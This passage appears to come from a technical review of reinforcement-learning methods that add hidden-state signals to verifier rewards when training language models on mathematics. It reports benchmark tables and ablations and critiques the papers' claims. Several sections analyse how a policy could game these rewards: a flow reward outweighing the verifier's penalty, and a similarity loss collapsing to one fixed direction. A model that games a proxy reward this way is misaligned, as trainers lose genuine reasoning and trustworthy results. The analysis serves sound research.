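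On five mathematics benchmarks, RLFR raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 42.8% with the verifier alone to 44.3%. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B went from 5.8% to 11.1%, although the instruction-tuned version scored 19.5% without this training. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the rise from 0 to 6.7% on each set amounts to two problems.

The ablations used a three-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 that also reads images.

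| Training | Mathematics | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier alone | 46.8 | 33.7 |
| RLFR | 49.2 | 33.8 |
| RLFR without the existing solutions | 45.6 | 31.3 |
| RLFR without updates from correct attempts | 46.8 | 32.4 |
| RLFR without the threshold of 0.6 | 47.6 | 32.6 |

Without the existing solutions, RLFR does worse than the verifier alone. The verifier-only run didn't train on those solutions, so some of the gain may come from the extra data rather than from rewarding hidden states. Fine-tuning the verifier-only model on the same solutions before reinforcement learning would make the comparison fairer. RLFR also loses its advantage in mathematics if the reference isn't updated during training, which fits the expectation that a fixed reference becomes outdated as the policy changes.

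### Aligning correct attempts

The remaining method, Hidden-Align, is the one from *Right Makes Might*. At the last token before the command that boxes the final answer, it makes the hidden states of correct attempts more alike. Strictly speaking, this is an extra loss and not a reward:

total loss = DAPO loss + 0.001 · (1 − average cosine similarity)

The average covers all pairs of correct attempts at the same problem. Problems with fewer than two correct attempts contribute nothing.

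In Fel and colleagues' terms, the similarity is "attached" because its gradient changes the hidden states directly, so the loss can fall without any change in the text. The loss is lowest when the hidden states of all correct attempts at a problem point in exactly the same direction, and nothing in the formula keeps the directions for different problems apart. A model that produced one fixed direction before every answer would have a perfect alignment score and probably no useful answers. Only the DAPO loss and the small weight of 0.001 discourage this outcome.

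The proposed explanation is that alignment removes traces of the route each attempt took and leaves a shared representation of the correct decision. Correct attempts are indeed more similar to each other than to incorrect ones. But the last layer's hidden state determines the next token, which at this position always begins the same box command. Part of the similarity may therefore reflect the upcoming command rather than the answer.

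The reported gains are the largest of the four methods. Averaged over eight mathematics benchmarks, Hidden-Align raised accuracy as follows:

| Model | DAPO | DAPO with Hidden-Align |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.4 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.0 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.3 | 65.7 |

The 4B model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 48.1 to 59.2. The chance that at least one of several attempts is correct also rose on six competition benchmarks, for most numbers of attempts, so the method doesn't seem to work just by making the model repeat its most common answer.

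The paper reports that aligning only the correct attempts worked better than the alternatives, which included aligning all attempts and pushing correct and incorrect ones apart. It also claims that the method adds no training overhead. This contradicts its algorithm, which first passes all attempts through the model to collect hidden states and then passes the correct ones through again to compute gradients.

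### What the verifier protects against

In all four methods, the hidden-state signal itself depends on the verifier.

| Method | Signal | What the verifier provides for it | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| POISE | Trained linear probe | Training labels | Baseline |
| SHEAR | Distance, untrained | Split into correct and incorrect attempts | Weight on each token's advantage |
| RLFR | Trained flow model | Choice of new reference attempts | Added reward for each token |
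| Hidden-Align | Cosine similarity, untrained | Choice of attempts to align | Added loss |

With POISE and SHEAR, a wrong answer can never have a positive advantage, because POISE keeps its baselines between 0 and 1 and SHEAR's weights are never negative. So a policy would gain nothing by writing "Thank you." instead of a solution, whatever its hidden states. RLFR has no such limit, because enough flow reward can cancel the verifier's penalty. Hidden-Align applies its loss only to correct attempts, but that loss encourages similarity rather than better reasoning.

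A verifier that checks only final answers can't catch wrong steps in a solution that reaches the correct answer. It also doesn't prevent a hidden-state signal from favouring one style of correct solution over others. The benchmarks check only final answers too, so none of these gains shows that the trained policies make fewer wrong steps.

These results don't show that a probe could replace the verifier. Only POISE trains a probe of the usual kind, and the probe's target deliberately excludes the correctness of the attempt it reads. Used as a reward, it would mostly give similar scores to all attempts at a problem. SHEAR needs the verifier to form its two groups, and Hidden-Align needs it to determine which attempts to align. RLFR could still compute rewards from its initial collection without the verifier, but when that collection was kept fixed, RLFR did no better than the verifier alone,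 even with the verifier included in its reward.

To test whether a probe can replace a verifier, training must exclude the verifier's results. In the Countdown study, the policy kept its accuracy while the verifier remained part of the reward, but lost it when the probe's score was the only reward.
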